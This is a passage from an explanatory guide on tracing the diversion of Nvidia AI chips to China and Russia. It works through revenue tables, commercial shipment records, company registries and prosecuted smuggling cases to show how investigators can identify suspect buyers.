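Even if the answer was entirely true, it didn't rule out diversion. A Singapore company could have bought chips, had them delivered to Malaysia, and sent them on to China without any of them entering Singapore. The ministry promised to investigate companies that used deception to evade export controls. The criminal cases Singapore has since brought concern particular servers rather than the billing total.

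### What the switch to headquarters revealed

The claim about multinationals can be partly tested because Nvidia changed how it reports revenue by location in November 2025. In its report for the quarter to October, it switched from customers' billing locations to their headquarters. It explained that the billing location often reflected where a customer centralised its invoices, and that headquarters gave a better picture of Nvidia's revenue. It also recalculated earlier periods, so there are now two geographic breakdowns of the same fiscal 2025 sales.

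| Fiscal 2025 revenue, $ million | By billing location | By headquarters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61,257 | 77,482 | +16,225 |
| Taiwan | 20,573 | 23,600 | +3,027 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17,108 | 25,048 | +7,940 |
| Singapore and all other countries | 31,559 | 4,367 | −27,192 |

Customers headquartered in Singapore now fall under "other", which totals $4.4 billion. Even if all of that came from Singaporean companies, at least $19.3 billion of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore, or more than four fifths, must have come from customers headquartered elsewhere. The ministry was therefore right that most of the billing came from foreign companies' offices. The recalculation also moved about twice as much revenue to the United States as to China.

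The increase for China means that companies headquartered in China or Hong Kong must have received invoices for at least $7.9 billion of Nvidia's products at addresses outside both. The same calculation for fiscal 2024 gives at least $2.0 billion. The tables don't show how much of the $7.9 billion was billed to Singapore, but if all of it was, it would have made up a third of Singapore's total.

This $7.9 billion is more relevant to export controls than the Singapore figure, because exporters already needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. But it isn't evidence of a violation, because the total includes every product Nvidia sells, from gaming cards to network equipment, and the H20 needed no licence until April 2025. In mid-2025 Nvidia stated that US-based customers had placed over 99% of the orders, by value, for the controlled data-centre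 computing products it had billed to Singapore that fiscal year. If the same was true a year earlier, the Chinese companies' invoices in Singapore were almost entirely for other products. Nvidia has not published the order records that would confirm this.

A customer's stated headquarters can also mislead. If a front company lists its headquarters as Singapore and hides its Chinese owner, its purchases would be classified as "other" regardless of who ends up with the chips.

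### Using the figures

Billing figures are most useful for deciding where to look. Between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, Nvidia's total revenue grew 2.1-fold and its billings to Singapore grew 3.5-fold. If billings to Singapore had grown only as fast as total revenue, they would have reached about $14.6 billion, or $9 billion less than they did. The extra growth could have come from American cloud companies moving more of their purchasing to Singapore, or from new buyers with no obvious use for the chips. An investigator could start by listing the companies in Singapore that buy at this scale and checking who owns them.

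Nvidia delivered less than $2.6 billion of products to Singapore in fiscal 2025, so a claim that it sent $20 billion of chips through the country's ports that year cannot be right. The $2.6 billion limit doesn't cover servers that Taiwanese or American manufacturers sent there with Nvidia's chips already inside. If Singapore's customs data showed $6 billion of AI server imports over the same period, both figures could be correct, and the investigator would know to look at the server makers' sales.

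A series by country can also reveal a break after a rule change, if the dates fit. Nvidia's billings to Singapore for the quarter to 29 October 2023 were about five times those of a year earlier, while its total revenue had tripled. The new export rule published that month first applied to Nvidia's strongest data-centre chips on 23 October, six days before the quarter ended. Most of the increase must therefore have come before the rule applied to those chips, although some buyers may have ordered in anticipation.

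The H20 restriction of April 2025 produced a clearer break. Nvidia's sales to Chinese-headquartered customers fell from $8.1 billion in the quarter ending October 2024 to $3.0 billion a year later, while its total revenue rose 62%. Sales in the "other" category, which includes customers headquartered in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, stayed at $1.1 billion. This suggests that buyers there did not replace the lost Chinese sales by ordering directly from Nvidia. Sales to Taiwanese-headquartered customers more than doubled, to $13.8 billion, so any replacement orders placed through Taiwanese server makers would be hidden in a much larger increase.

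Nvidia's change of reporting method can be mistaken for a change in sales. Its fiscal 2025 report gives $17.1 billion for China and its fiscal 2026 report gives $19.7 billion, an apparent increase of 15%. Measured by headquarters in both years, sales fell by 21%. The Singapore series stops after the quarter to July 2025, so as long as Nvidia reports only by headquarters, its accounts can't show how billings to Singapore respond to later rule changes.

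### Sales through server makers

All of these figures depend on whom Nvidia counts as its customer. It sells directly to some large users, and to server makers, distributors and companies that assemble systems. Many of the cloud companies, businesses and public bodies that operate the chips buy from one of these intermediaries, and Nvidia calls them indirect customers. In fiscal 2026, two unnamed direct customers accounted for 36% of its revenue.

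This makes Taiwan the least informative line in the table by headquarters. Nvidia recorded $42.3 billion from Taiwanese-headquartered customers in fiscal 2026 and estimated that 76% of their data-centre purchases were for end customers based in the United States and Europe. The other 24%, at most $10.2 billion, has no breakdown by country and could be more than twice as large as the whole "other" line. It would include servers for lawful users in Taiwan, Japan or Malaysia, along with any that a reseller later sent to China.

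The 76% is also an estimate. In its fiscal 2025 report, Nvidia says it works out indirect sales from purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources, and warns that actual sales may differ. If a reseller ordered servers in the name of an American client and then sent them to Shenzhen, Nvidia could count the chips as sales to an American end customer.

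## Tracing individual shipments with commercial trade records

Records of individual shipments often name the companies that pass servers along, which customs totals and Nvidia's accounts do not. Data firms such as ImportGenius and Panjiva collect these records from many countries and sell searchable access to them. A good record gives the sender, the receiver, the model of server and its declared value, but many shipments of AI chips leave no record that the public can buy.

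### What a shipment record contains

Data firms sell two kinds of document as shipment data. A manifest is the carrier's list of the cargo on board, compiled from bills of lading. A customs declaration is what the importer or exporter told customs about the goods.

The US shipment records sold commercially are mostly manifests for goods arriving by sea. eCFR's *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports* lists the 22 items that the US government releases from each manifest. These include a description of the goods and their weight, but no value or HS code. For goods leaving by sea, journalists are allowed to copy the shipper's name but not the receiver's, which is usually the name diversion investigators most want.

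Indian and Vietnamese records are more useful for tracing chips because they contain what companies declared to customs.

| Item | US imports by sea | US exports by sea | Indian and Vietnamese declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Yes, unless hidden on request | Yes, unless hidden on request | Usually |
| Receiver | Yes, unless hidden on request | No | Usually |
| Description | Yes | General only | Yes, often with the model |
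| HS code | No | No | Yes |
| Value | No | No | Yes |
| Air cargo | No | No | Yes |

### Open countries, closed countries and air freight

In 2022, India tried to stop the trade in its customs records. *Section 135AA of The Customs Act, 1962* (lawx.in) makes it an offence to publish the value, classification or quantity of a company's declared goods in a way that identifies the company. The maximum penalty is six months in prison and a fine of 50,000 rupees, then about $600. Khaitan & Co's *Union Budget 2022* (2022) lists exceptions, including one for companies that consent. According to Udayavani's *Finance Ministry makes unauthorised publication of export-import data compoundable offence* (2022), an offender can avoid prosecution by paying 100,000 rupees. The law hasn't ended the trade, since Bloomberg used Indian import data two years later.

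Vietnamese records have also produced several leads on chips. All Eyes on Wagner, an open-source investigation group, used them to find exports of eight and sixteen A100s to a company in Hong Kong in 2024. It also found that Vietnam's A100s came from Taiwan, although the trade data listed Nvidia's Singapore branch as the supplier. An analyst who assumed the chips were shipped from the supplier's address would have traced them to Singapore instead of Taiwan.

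Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong generally publish trade totals but keep individual declarations private. Canada also keeps them private, and ImportGenius (2026) has promoted a newspaper feature calling for an end to its "trade-data secrecy". Records from a country that releases declarations can still reveal its trade with one that doesn't. For example, Vietnam's import records show shipments from Taiwan. But a server flown from Taiwan to Singapore and then to Hong Kong may leave no commercially available record.

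AI servers usually travel by air. A server worth $260,000 weighs roughly 100 kilograms, so air freight costs little relative to its price. This makes the US manifests much less useful, because they cover only ships. Panjiva and ImportGenius sued for access to aircraft manifests and lost in the Second Circuit's *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection* (2020). The statute they relied on, as printed in GovInfo's *Title 19—Customs Duties*, contains the garbled phrase "vessel vessel or aircraft manifest", but the court held, according to Justia's summary, that the government has to disclose only ships' manifests. A separate regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, exempts from disclosure the data that carriers send to US customs in advance about air, rail and truck cargo.

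According to court documents described by The Wire China, a company called Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards (circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips inside a server) from Lenovo for $10.8 million in October 2024. A courier collected them in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong. None of the US manifest data on sale would have included the flight out of New York.

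### From a product name to a group of companies

An investigator usually starts with the most specific search terms: chip names such as "H100" and the manufacturer's part numbers. Part numbers produce fewer false matches, since "H100" could also be the name of a pump or a printer. The investigator next searches the HS codes for servers and computer parts, sorting the results by unit value to catch expensive goods whose descriptions leave out the chip, and then searches for server makers' model names. Each search produces names of senders and receivers, and the investigator then looks up those companies' other shipments.

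The best-documented example of tracing shipments this way involves Russia, which the United States also bars from buying advanced AI chips. *How a Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (Lin, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024), a Bloomberg investigation, found that the Indian pharmaceutical company Shreya Life Sciences exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024. The full article, republished by The Edge Malaysia (2024), gives the average price per server ($260,000), the HS code (8471.50) and the names of two Russian buyers, Main Chain and I.S.

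Between January 2022 and August 2024, Shreya sold Russia only $22 million worth of pharmaceuticals. Its server exports over five months were worth more than ten times that. Main Chain also bought technology from a second Indian company, Hayers Infotech, which was registered at Shreya's address in Mumbai.

Shreya's exports were legal in India, which has not joined the sanctions on Russia. The United States sanctioned the company in October 2024, according to Beven's Economist article *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*.

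Dell sells the XE9680 with either Nvidia or AMD processors, so the model name alone does not identify the chips inside. Bloomberg had specification data for 998 of the 1,111 servers, and these showed H100s. At eight chips each, that makes 7,984 H100s, with 113 servers unconfirmed. TechSpot's *Russia skirts sanctions, acquires Nvidia, AMD chips* separates the confirmed servers from the unconfirmed ones. The Decoder's *Indian company ships $300 million worth of AI servers to Russia* states that all the servers contain H100s, which would add 904 unconfirmed chips to the total.

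The totals in different articles also vary, mostly because they measure different things.

| Reported total | What it covers | Data firm | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | Shreya's XE9680 servers to Russia, April to August 2024 | ImportGenius and NBD | The Edge Malaysia |
| $322 million | Shreya's technology exports to Russia in 2024 | The Trade Vision | Beven |
| $434 million | High-tech exports to Russia by Shreya and Hayers since February 2022 | Not specified | The Edge Malaysia |

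Multiplying 1,111 servers by $260,000 gives about $289 million, which fits the rounded $300 million. The three totals overlap, so adding them would count many servers more than once. Their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because different data firms may have obtained copies of the same customs records.

### Removing duplicates and checking prices

A single shipment can appear several times in a database. The exporting and importing countries may each have a record of it, and two data firms may sell the same record in slightly different forms. For sea cargo, a freight forwarder (a company that arranges transport for others) may issue its own bill of lading for goods that also appear on the shipping line's bill.

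Suppose an export record shows four servers worth $1.04 million leaving Malaysia on 3 March, and an import record shows four servers worth $1.06 million reaching India on 5 March. These are probably the same four servers, with freight and insurance added to the import value. But if two Malaysian export records for 3 March list four servers each under different declaration numbers, the buyer may well have ordered eight, and deleting one record as a duplicate would omit half the order.

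Published shipment counts can be hard to check because one declaration can have several lines. All Eyes on Wagner reports six shipments worth $642,060 in total, but its article seems to describe only four, two from Vietnam and two from Malaysia. The other two could be separate shipments or extra lines on the same declarations.

Comparing a shipment's declared value with market prices helps catch errors and false descriptions. Reported deals give a rough scale. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a 2026 US case involving 750 servers worth about $170 million. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* relays a New York Times report about a trader who showed evidence of moving more than 2,000 chips from Hong Kong to mainland China.

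| Goods | Total value | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Dell XE9680 servers to Russia | About $300 million | $260,000 per server |
| H100 baseboards sold by Lenovo | $10.8 million for 60 | $180,000 per baseboard |
| Servers in the 2026 US case | About $170 million for 750 | About $227,000 per server |
| Chips from Hong Kong to mainland China | $103 million for over 2,000 | Under $51,500 per chip |

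If a record values an H100 server at $20,000, that is too low for a complete server. The sender may have understated the value, the server may have been shipped without its chips, or the data firm may have misread the currency. A record of eight "units" for $260,000 more likely describes one server with eight chips than eight heavily discounted servers. Confusing the two can change an estimate by a factor of eight, so it is worth checking the original description before multiplying.

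Plausible prices vary widely. Eight chips in the Hong Kong deal, at close to $51,500 each, would have cost about $412,000, more than twice the price of a Lenovo baseboard. Beven quotes an industry executive who put the markup on banned chips at 30–50%. An unusually high price may therefore indicate diversion, and an unusually low one may indicate a false declaration.

### Linking an import to an export

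Diversion through a third country involves at least two shipments, one in and one out, and the investigator has to show that they contained the same goods. Matching serial numbers would be the best evidence, but shipment records seldom include them, so investigators usually link shipments by model, quantity, dates and companies.

In Shreya's case, Indian import data show 1,407 XE9680 servers arriving from Malaysia between March and August 2024. The exports to Russia began a month after these imports and totaled 1,111 servers. Shipping documents for at least 834 of those listed Malaysia as the country of origin. This is strong evidence that most of the servers sent to Russia had come through Malaysia, but it does not establish that all 1,111 were among the 1,407.

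Dell's Indian subsidiary ordered the servers from Malaysia, with Dell's Singapore branch as the supplier, and Shreya exported them. The trade records also don't show how the servers passed from Dell's subsidiary to Shreya, because a sale within India crosses no border. Dell said it had stopped selling in Russia in February 2022 and required its resellers to follow export controls.

Iyoha and colleagues used a stricter test, which requires the same firm to import and export the product and would have missed Shreya. An investigator can relax this requirement when the product is rare and expensive enough. When a drugmaker exports hundreds of the servers that Dell has just imported, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

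An earlier finding did pass the stricter test. C4ADS (2024) identified a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that had also sent "similar server hardware" to a recipient in Beijing. Since the hardware was only described as "similar", the company could have kept the Nvidia servers for a customer in Vietnam and sent Beijing a version with permitted chips.

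### Fifty shipments to Hong Kong and China

The 50 shipments that C4ADS (2026) traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia are the broadest published set of this kind for AI chips. At about $13.4 million in total, they averaged

$13.4 million / 50 = $268,000.

That is close to the $260,000 price of one of Shreya's eight-chip servers. If every shipment was such a server, the set contained about 410 chips. If they were all baseboards at Lenovo's price, it contained about 600. The average isn't enough to determine what was shipped, because a mix of a few large shipments and many small boxes of cards could produce the same figure.

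Either number is tiny compared with the estimated scale of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, and the C4ADS shipments would be at most about 0.2% of its lowest estimate. Hao Global's single purchase from Lenovo was worth about four fifths as much as all 50 C4ADS shipments combined.

C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and it considers its total almost certainly too low. The method also selects for senders who wrote "A100" or "H100" on the paperwork, perhaps because they didn't know the US rules or didn't expect anyone to check. More careful smugglers would not appear, so the 50 shipments may not represent the usual routes or shipment sizes.

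Whether each shipment was lawful depends on the chip model and the shipment date. An H100 sent to China at any time from 2023 to 2025 needed a licence, and BIS is unlikely to have granted one for a small consignment from Vietnam.

Trade records show far larger amounts for the first part of the journey. Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* relays a New York Times investigation of Aivres, the Californian arm of the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur. Trade records analysed by ImportGenius and the Times showed that Aivres had exported more than $3 billion of servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, sending them first to Southeast Asia. C4ADS puts the cloud firm Megaspeed's imports at $4.6 billion. Each amount is more than 200 times the value of the 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China.

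One explanation is that most of the imported chips stayed in Southeast Asian data centres. Another is that companies declare servers accurately on the way into the region, where the import can be lawful, and falsely on the way out. Both would produce large recorded imports and small recorded exports, so analysts can't distinguish between them using shipment records.

### False descriptions, missing names and freight forwarders

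A text search finds goods only if someone described them recognisably. Newsio's *U.S. Uncovers Scheme to Reroute Nvidia GPUs Worth $160 Million to China* (2025) reports prosecutors' allegations that workers in US warehouses relabelled Nvidia GPUs under made-up brand names and described them as generic parts. A search for "Nvidia" would miss those shipments. A search by unit value might find them, but only if the sender declared the real price.

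Odd descriptions are hard to interpret. All Eyes on Wagner found a Malaysian consignment to China labelled "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming cards and no GeForce H100 exists, so the group suggested that the sender might have been disguising the goods. But a smuggler trying to hide an H100 would presumably not name it, and a clerk could have produced the same label by adding the chip's name to a standard description of graphics cards.

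Relying on brand names can also overstate shipments of data-centre chips. A Reuters investigation carried by The Standard found that Hong Kong companies shipped $17.6 million of Nvidia goods to Russia between August and December 2023. These included the Jetson TX2, a small module used in drones and widely sold second-hand, so the total is not a measure of data-centre chip shipments.

Companies can also have their names removed from US records. An importer only has to send customs a certification and does not need to provide evidence that disclosure would harm it. Its name is then hidden for two years, and it can renew the request or extend it to its suppliers. If a company disappears from the data, an investigator may therefore wrongly conclude that it has stopped trading.

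Even a complete record may name only a freight forwarder. All Eyes on Wagner found Malaysian consignments whose named sender was a logistics firm, and the group could not identify the supplier. It found that Malaysian companies had imported A100s from a firm in Mumbai the year before, but nothing in the published records connects those chips to the ones that went to China.

The buyer was no easier to trace. All Eyes on Wagner could not identify the Chinese company, only an address in Chengdu's high-tech zone. It suggested that the chips could benefit a Huawei computing centre in the city, but being in the same district is very weak evidence that the centre was the customer. Reuters had similar trouble tracing a company that had shipped chips to Russia. At the company's Hong Kong address, it found a mouldy room with hundreds of letters from the companies registry.

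## Finding out who owns and controls a buyer

Shipment records often lead to a little-known company. An investigator then needs to find out who owns it, because export rules can depend on ownership. In 2025, a Singapore company with a Singaporean parent could buy an H200 server without a licence, but the exporter needed one if the company's ultimate parent was headquartered in Shenzhen. The invoice and air waybill would have looked the same in both cases.

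Ownership matters less for sales inside the United States. Selling a server to a company in San Jose is not an export, so a Chinese-owned firm there can generally buy chips that its parent could not. The parent matters when the firm sends the chips abroad for its own use. The November 2026 rule for Malaysia and four other countries exempts buyers with US headquarters, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The older licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents would still apply to a Chinese-owned Californian firm, even if it qualified for that exemption.

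The Entity List is BIS's list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled US goods. BIS long treated a listed company's subsidiaries as separate companies, so the restrictions did not automatically cover them. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended that change in November 2025, initially for a year. An analyst who finds that a buyer has a listed parent therefore needs to know the size of the parent's stake and the date of the sale to tell whether the restrictions extended to the buyer.

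### From a company name to a person

Suppose an import record names a Singapore company that received $30 million worth of servers. The investigator starts with the company's registry profile and reads it in roughly this order:

1. The incorporation date, compared with the date of the first shipment and of any recent change in the export rules.
2. The stated business and the paid-up capital, compared with the size of the order.
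3. The registered address, and how many other companies use it.
4. The directors, and which other companies they run.
5. The shareholders.

If the only shareholder is a Hong Kong company, the investigator repeats the steps there. The Hong Kong records may show that a company in Shenzhen owns it, and the Chinese registry may show that two people own the Shenzhen company. The search ends at a person, a government body or a company whose shares are so widely held that nobody controls it. It can also end at a company registered in a place such as the British Virgin Islands, where the public can't see shareholder records.

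Percentages need care along the way. If a woman in Shenzhen owns 60% of the Hong Kong company, which owns 60% of the Singapore buyer, her share of the buyer is

0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

She still controls the buyer because she can outvote everyone else at both levels. An analyst who looked only at the 36% would wrongly conclude that someone else was in charge.

Owners and directors change, so investigators should save a dated copy of each record. A company that had a Chinese parent in 2026 may have had a different parent when it bought the chips.

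### What the registries disclose

| Registry | Directors or managers | Shareholders | Beneficial owners | Other useful details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Collected but not public | Capital, stated business, many companies' accounts |
| Malaysia | Yes | Yes | Collected but not public | Capital, stated business, many companies' accounts |
| Hong Kong | Yes | Yes | Companies keep a list for the authorities | Capital, former names, loans secured on assets |
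| United States | Depends on the state | Rarely | Not public | Filing history; stated business in some states |
| China | Yes | Yes for limited companies; founders only for joint-stock companies | Not public | Capital, permitted business, penalties, pledged shares |

The Asian registries charge small fees for most of these documents, so an investigator can often trace two or three levels of ownership in an afternoon. The Chinese registry is detailed but often blocked for users abroad.

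Of the five, the United States is the hardest place to identify owners. Each state keeps its own register. Florida posts company filings online for free, but these usually name the people who run a company, not its owners. Delaware's free search gives little more than a company's name, its formation date and an agent who accepts its mail. The federal government planned a non-public register of beneficial owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it.

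### Exchange filings, court files, job adverts and old websites

Stock exchange filings can reveal who owns a buyer when the state registry doesn't list its shareholders. Listed companies have to name their main subsidiaries and usually have to announce large deals, so an investigator can start with a suspected parent and check whether its filings mention the buyer.

Court files can show who controlled a company in practice, including details no registry would show, such as who was operating a bank account. Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* describes a case involving a man who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. Prosecutors accuse him of falsely telling the server maker Supermicro that the company would be the end user of certain goods, and of getting access to a bank account to make and receive the company's transfers.

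Archived copies of a company's website can preserve old names, addresses and partner lists that it later removed. Job adverts can reveal where it operates. An advert from a supposedly Indonesian cloud company for technicians in Shanghai to install B300s (newer Blackwell chips) is worth following up, although it shows only a plan. Websites and adverts also contain only what the company chose to write. For example, *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) relays that a firm called Topmost describes itself as an authorised reseller for the server maker 2CRSi. An investigator would want 2CRSi to confirm that.

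### Warning signs and lawful reasons for them

Each of the usual warning signs also appears in ordinary business.

| Warning sign | Why it attracts attention | A lawful reason | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new company | Someone may have created it for one purchase | Developers often set up a new company for each data centre | Who is financing the project |
| Orders far larger than its capital | Someone else must be paying | A parent or bank is lending the money | Parent's accounts, registered loans |
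| A shared address | The companies may be one operation | A company-secretary firm lends its address to many clients | How many companies use the address |
| A shared director | One person may control several buyers | Singapore and Malaysia require a resident director, so foreign owners hire one | How many boards the director sits on |
| An unrelated trade | The company may be a front | The company changed its business, or never updated its registration | Staff, premises, earlier customers |

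A shared address is much stronger evidence of a connection when two companies use it than when two thousand do. Newness is also a weak sign in this industry, because the AI boom has produced so many new companies. Nvidia approved Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud firm, within four days of its creation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The quick approval raises questions about how Nvidia checked the company, but it is weak evidence of what Megaspeed later did with its chips.

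Several signs can also have the same cause. A company set up to build a single data centre will be new, have little capital, and share an address and directors with its parent's other projects. It shows four of the five signs, but treating them as independent evidence would greatly exaggerate the case against it.

### Janford Realtor

Prosecutors say Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, bought Nvidia chips for customers in China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes the indictment of four people, two of whom allegedly owned and controlled Janford. Despite its name, the company allegedly never took part in a real estate transaction.

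Prosecutors allege that the group exported 400 A100s to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. They say officers stopped two more exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other of 50 H200s. The group allegedly sent its goods through Malaysia and Thailand and received over $3.89 million in wire transfers from China.

The name of the buyer, Janford, could have been enough to raise a supplier's doubts. FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that the US attorney asked what a Tampa realty company was doing "sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand". The supplier could then have searched Florida's public register of real-estate licences and the county's property deeds. If prosecutors are right, Janford would not have appeared in the deeds as a buyer or seller. That alone wouldn't have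 proved much, since a broker's name need not appear in a deed and a new property firm may not have closed its first deal. But together with an order for hundreds of AI chips, it would have justified asking who the chips were for.

The public records would have been less useful to a journalist, who would first have needed a reason to look up Janford. Export declarations for air shipments from the United States are private, so a search of shipment data probably would not have revealed the company's name.

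Checks on the buyer also fail if the supplier is part of the scheme. Prosecutors allege that one of the four defendants supplied chips to the group through his own electronics company in Alabama.

### Metacarbon

ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, bought Nvidia products from Supermicro and declared that the end user was Metacarbon, a customer in Singapore. One 2023 invoice was for more than $28.4 million. According to the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*, a US export control officer in Singapore could not verify that the chips had arrived and found that Metacarbon did not exist at its stated address.

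Anyone could have looked up Metacarbon in Singapore's company registry before the sale. The search would have shown immediately whether the company existed and, if it did, given its incorporation date, capital and address to compare with a $28.4 million order. A registered office can lawfully be a company secretary's office, so Supermicro would also have needed the address where Metacarbon planned to run the servers, which someone could then have visited.

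ALX's founding date was another clue. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* (2025) notes that the founders set up ALX shortly after the United States began requiring licences for these chips. California's registry would have shown the date. A new reseller is not suspicious in itself, but one that quickly places orders worth tens of millions of dollars for an unknown foreign customer deserves a closer look.

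The strongest evidence was private. Investigators found that ALX had sent at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. ALX had received no money from the companies it was supposedly exporting to, but numerous payments from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. An outsider could have found that Metacarbon was doubtful, but would have needed bank records to learn who was paying.

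### Chinese-owned Nvidia partners in California

In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified two Chinese-owned Nvidia customers in the United States, RiCloud AI and Aivres, based on analysis by the research group C4ADS.

RiCloud, based in San Jose, belongs to Yuxing InfoTech, which is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong. *CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about 10 weeks after it was incorporated, and that Nvidia counts its sales to RiCloud as US sales. Nvidia's revenue tables by customer headquarters may therefore understate sales to Chinese-owned companies.

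This year RiCloud agreed to lease 300 B300 servers for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company known for importing whisky. At eight chips per server, that would be 2,400 chips. Deutscher reports that the company made a profit of $609,000 last year, so the lease is worth almost 200 times its annual profit. The company might have found a backer and changed its business, as many small firms have done during the AI boom, or it might be acting for somebody else. The first things to establish are who will use the servers and where the servers are, because if they stay in California, they haven't been exported.

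Aivres used to share the name Inspur with its Chinese parent, which has been on the Entity List since March 2023. According to Faisal, trade records show that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of goods to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. About $3 billion of that was the Blackwell equipment that the New York Times had already reported.

Deutscher calls Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur, while Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports only that "some claim" Inspur owns part of it. Aivres's former name is good evidence of a connection, but it doesn't show how large Inspur's stake is. The size matters under a rule that applies to companies at least half owned by a listed company, because the rule would cover a company with a 51% stake held by a listed company but not one with a 49% stake.

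CBS identified the owners of two Nvidia customers, RiCloud and Aivres, and found that both companies could buy Nvidia's best chips. It did not show that either one sent a chip to China, and it refers to "potential access". The US government has not accused either company of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026). An investigator would next have to run the same ownership checks on the companies that bought or leased servers from RiCloud and Aivres. The Wall Street Journal traced one such chain from Aivres to a data centre in Jakarta, where a Shanghai startup was renting the chips. Lawyers considered that arrangement legal at the time.

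On 4 December, CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) reported that the Chinese government partly owns another Nvidia partner, in Southeast Asia. The size of the stake matters here too, because a minority shareholder in Beijing does not necessarily make the company Chinese under the export rules.

### Hong Kong parents and Shanghai filings

*Hunter-Gatherer* (2026), a July briefing from Datenna, which sells data on Chinese firms, examines how Chinese chip companies arrange their ownership. It covers 96 companies in which China's national semiconductor fund has invested. Of these, 26 have a direct parent in Hong Kong and 16 have a shareholder linked to Hong Kong. The United States has blacklisted nine of the 96.

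Datenna argues that structures used to raise money abroad can also help move restricted chips into China. That is plausible, but the companies whose ownership it maps in detail, SMIC and Hua Hong, make chips and are not known to buy smuggled Nvidia servers. The briefing also describes six alleged evasion cases worth an estimated $2.8 billion, involving shell companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Its ownership figures don't connect those cases to the 26 companies. A Hong Kong parent seems to be a poor warning sign by itself, since about 27% of the fund's companies have one and raising capital is enough to explain it.

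Filings in China provided much more direct evidence in late November 2026. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Rises 4.7% as Shanghai Filings Renew Export Questions* (2026) describes a document in which a borrower pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, as collateral for a $14 million loan. Another record lists a GB200 server at the same address in Shanghai. Free Malaysia Today carried a Bloomberg report that two Chinese firms had installed the Blackwell equipment there and that the site had links to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang.

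A loan document is better evidence of possession than an advert, because a lender has a reason to check that its collateral exists, but it is weaker evidence than an inspection. The loan is a poor guide to the rack's price. It works out to about $194,000 for each of the rack's 72 chips, far more than traders reportedly paid for earlier chips, so the lender may have had other collateral as well.

Blackwell data-centre chips in Shanghai strongly suggest a violation, but the filings don't show who brought them in, by what route, or whether Huang was involved. A "link" between a person and a site can mean ownership, a former directorship or a lease, and each supports a different conclusion.

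Filings about older chips are harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner's Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026) reports that Aperia, a Singapore-based Nvidia partner, bought Dell servers containing H800s, and that Chinese government filings later linked the servers to a company in Shanghai. Sellers could supply H800s to China without a licence until October 2023, so whether the transfer was lawful could depend on its date. Bloomberg, the original source, did not say how the Shanghai firm acquired the servers.

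### Nominees, namesakes and people named by mistake

A nominee shareholder holds shares for somebody else, and a nominee director often sits on a board at somebody else's direction. Both are common and usually lawful. Since 2025, Singapore has required companies to report their nominees to the registry. The public can see who is a nominee but not whom they represent. If a front company doesn't report its nominee shareholder, the nominee will appear to own it.

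Investigators can sometimes find out who is behind a nominee by checking who guarantees the company's loans, signs its contracts or answers its phone. These are clues to control, but a hired accountant might do all three.

Matching people by name is risky, especially when Chinese names are written in Latin letters. The man charged in the Luxuriate Your Life case is Li Ming, a very common name that could represent several combinations of Chinese characters. A search for "Li Ming" across Asian registries would return many unrelated directors. A reliable match needs the characters and at least one other detail, such as a partial identity number or a home address. Companies are easier to match because each has a registration number that stays the same when its name changes.

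A mistake can cause the people involved to lose bank accounts and customers, even if it is later corrected. A nominee director may know little about the business, so publishing that person's name can do harm without identifying who was responsible. Before publishing, an investigator should ask the people named for an explanation and claim no more than the record shows. For example, "The registry listed her as a director in March 2025" is safer than "she ran the company".

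True statements can also mislead when they appear together. Deutscher mentions Topmost's claim to be a 2CRSi reseller, then reports that 2CRSi received a grand jury subpoena about a client it had itself reported to the authorities. The client is unnamed, but a reader could easily assume it was Topmost. In the Janford case, the computing company Corvex had to deny any involvement because one of the defendants had worked for it as a consultant. Corvex told Fortune (2025) that it had been about to hire him as an employee and had withdrawn the offer.

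## Searching Chinese procurement notices for restricted chips

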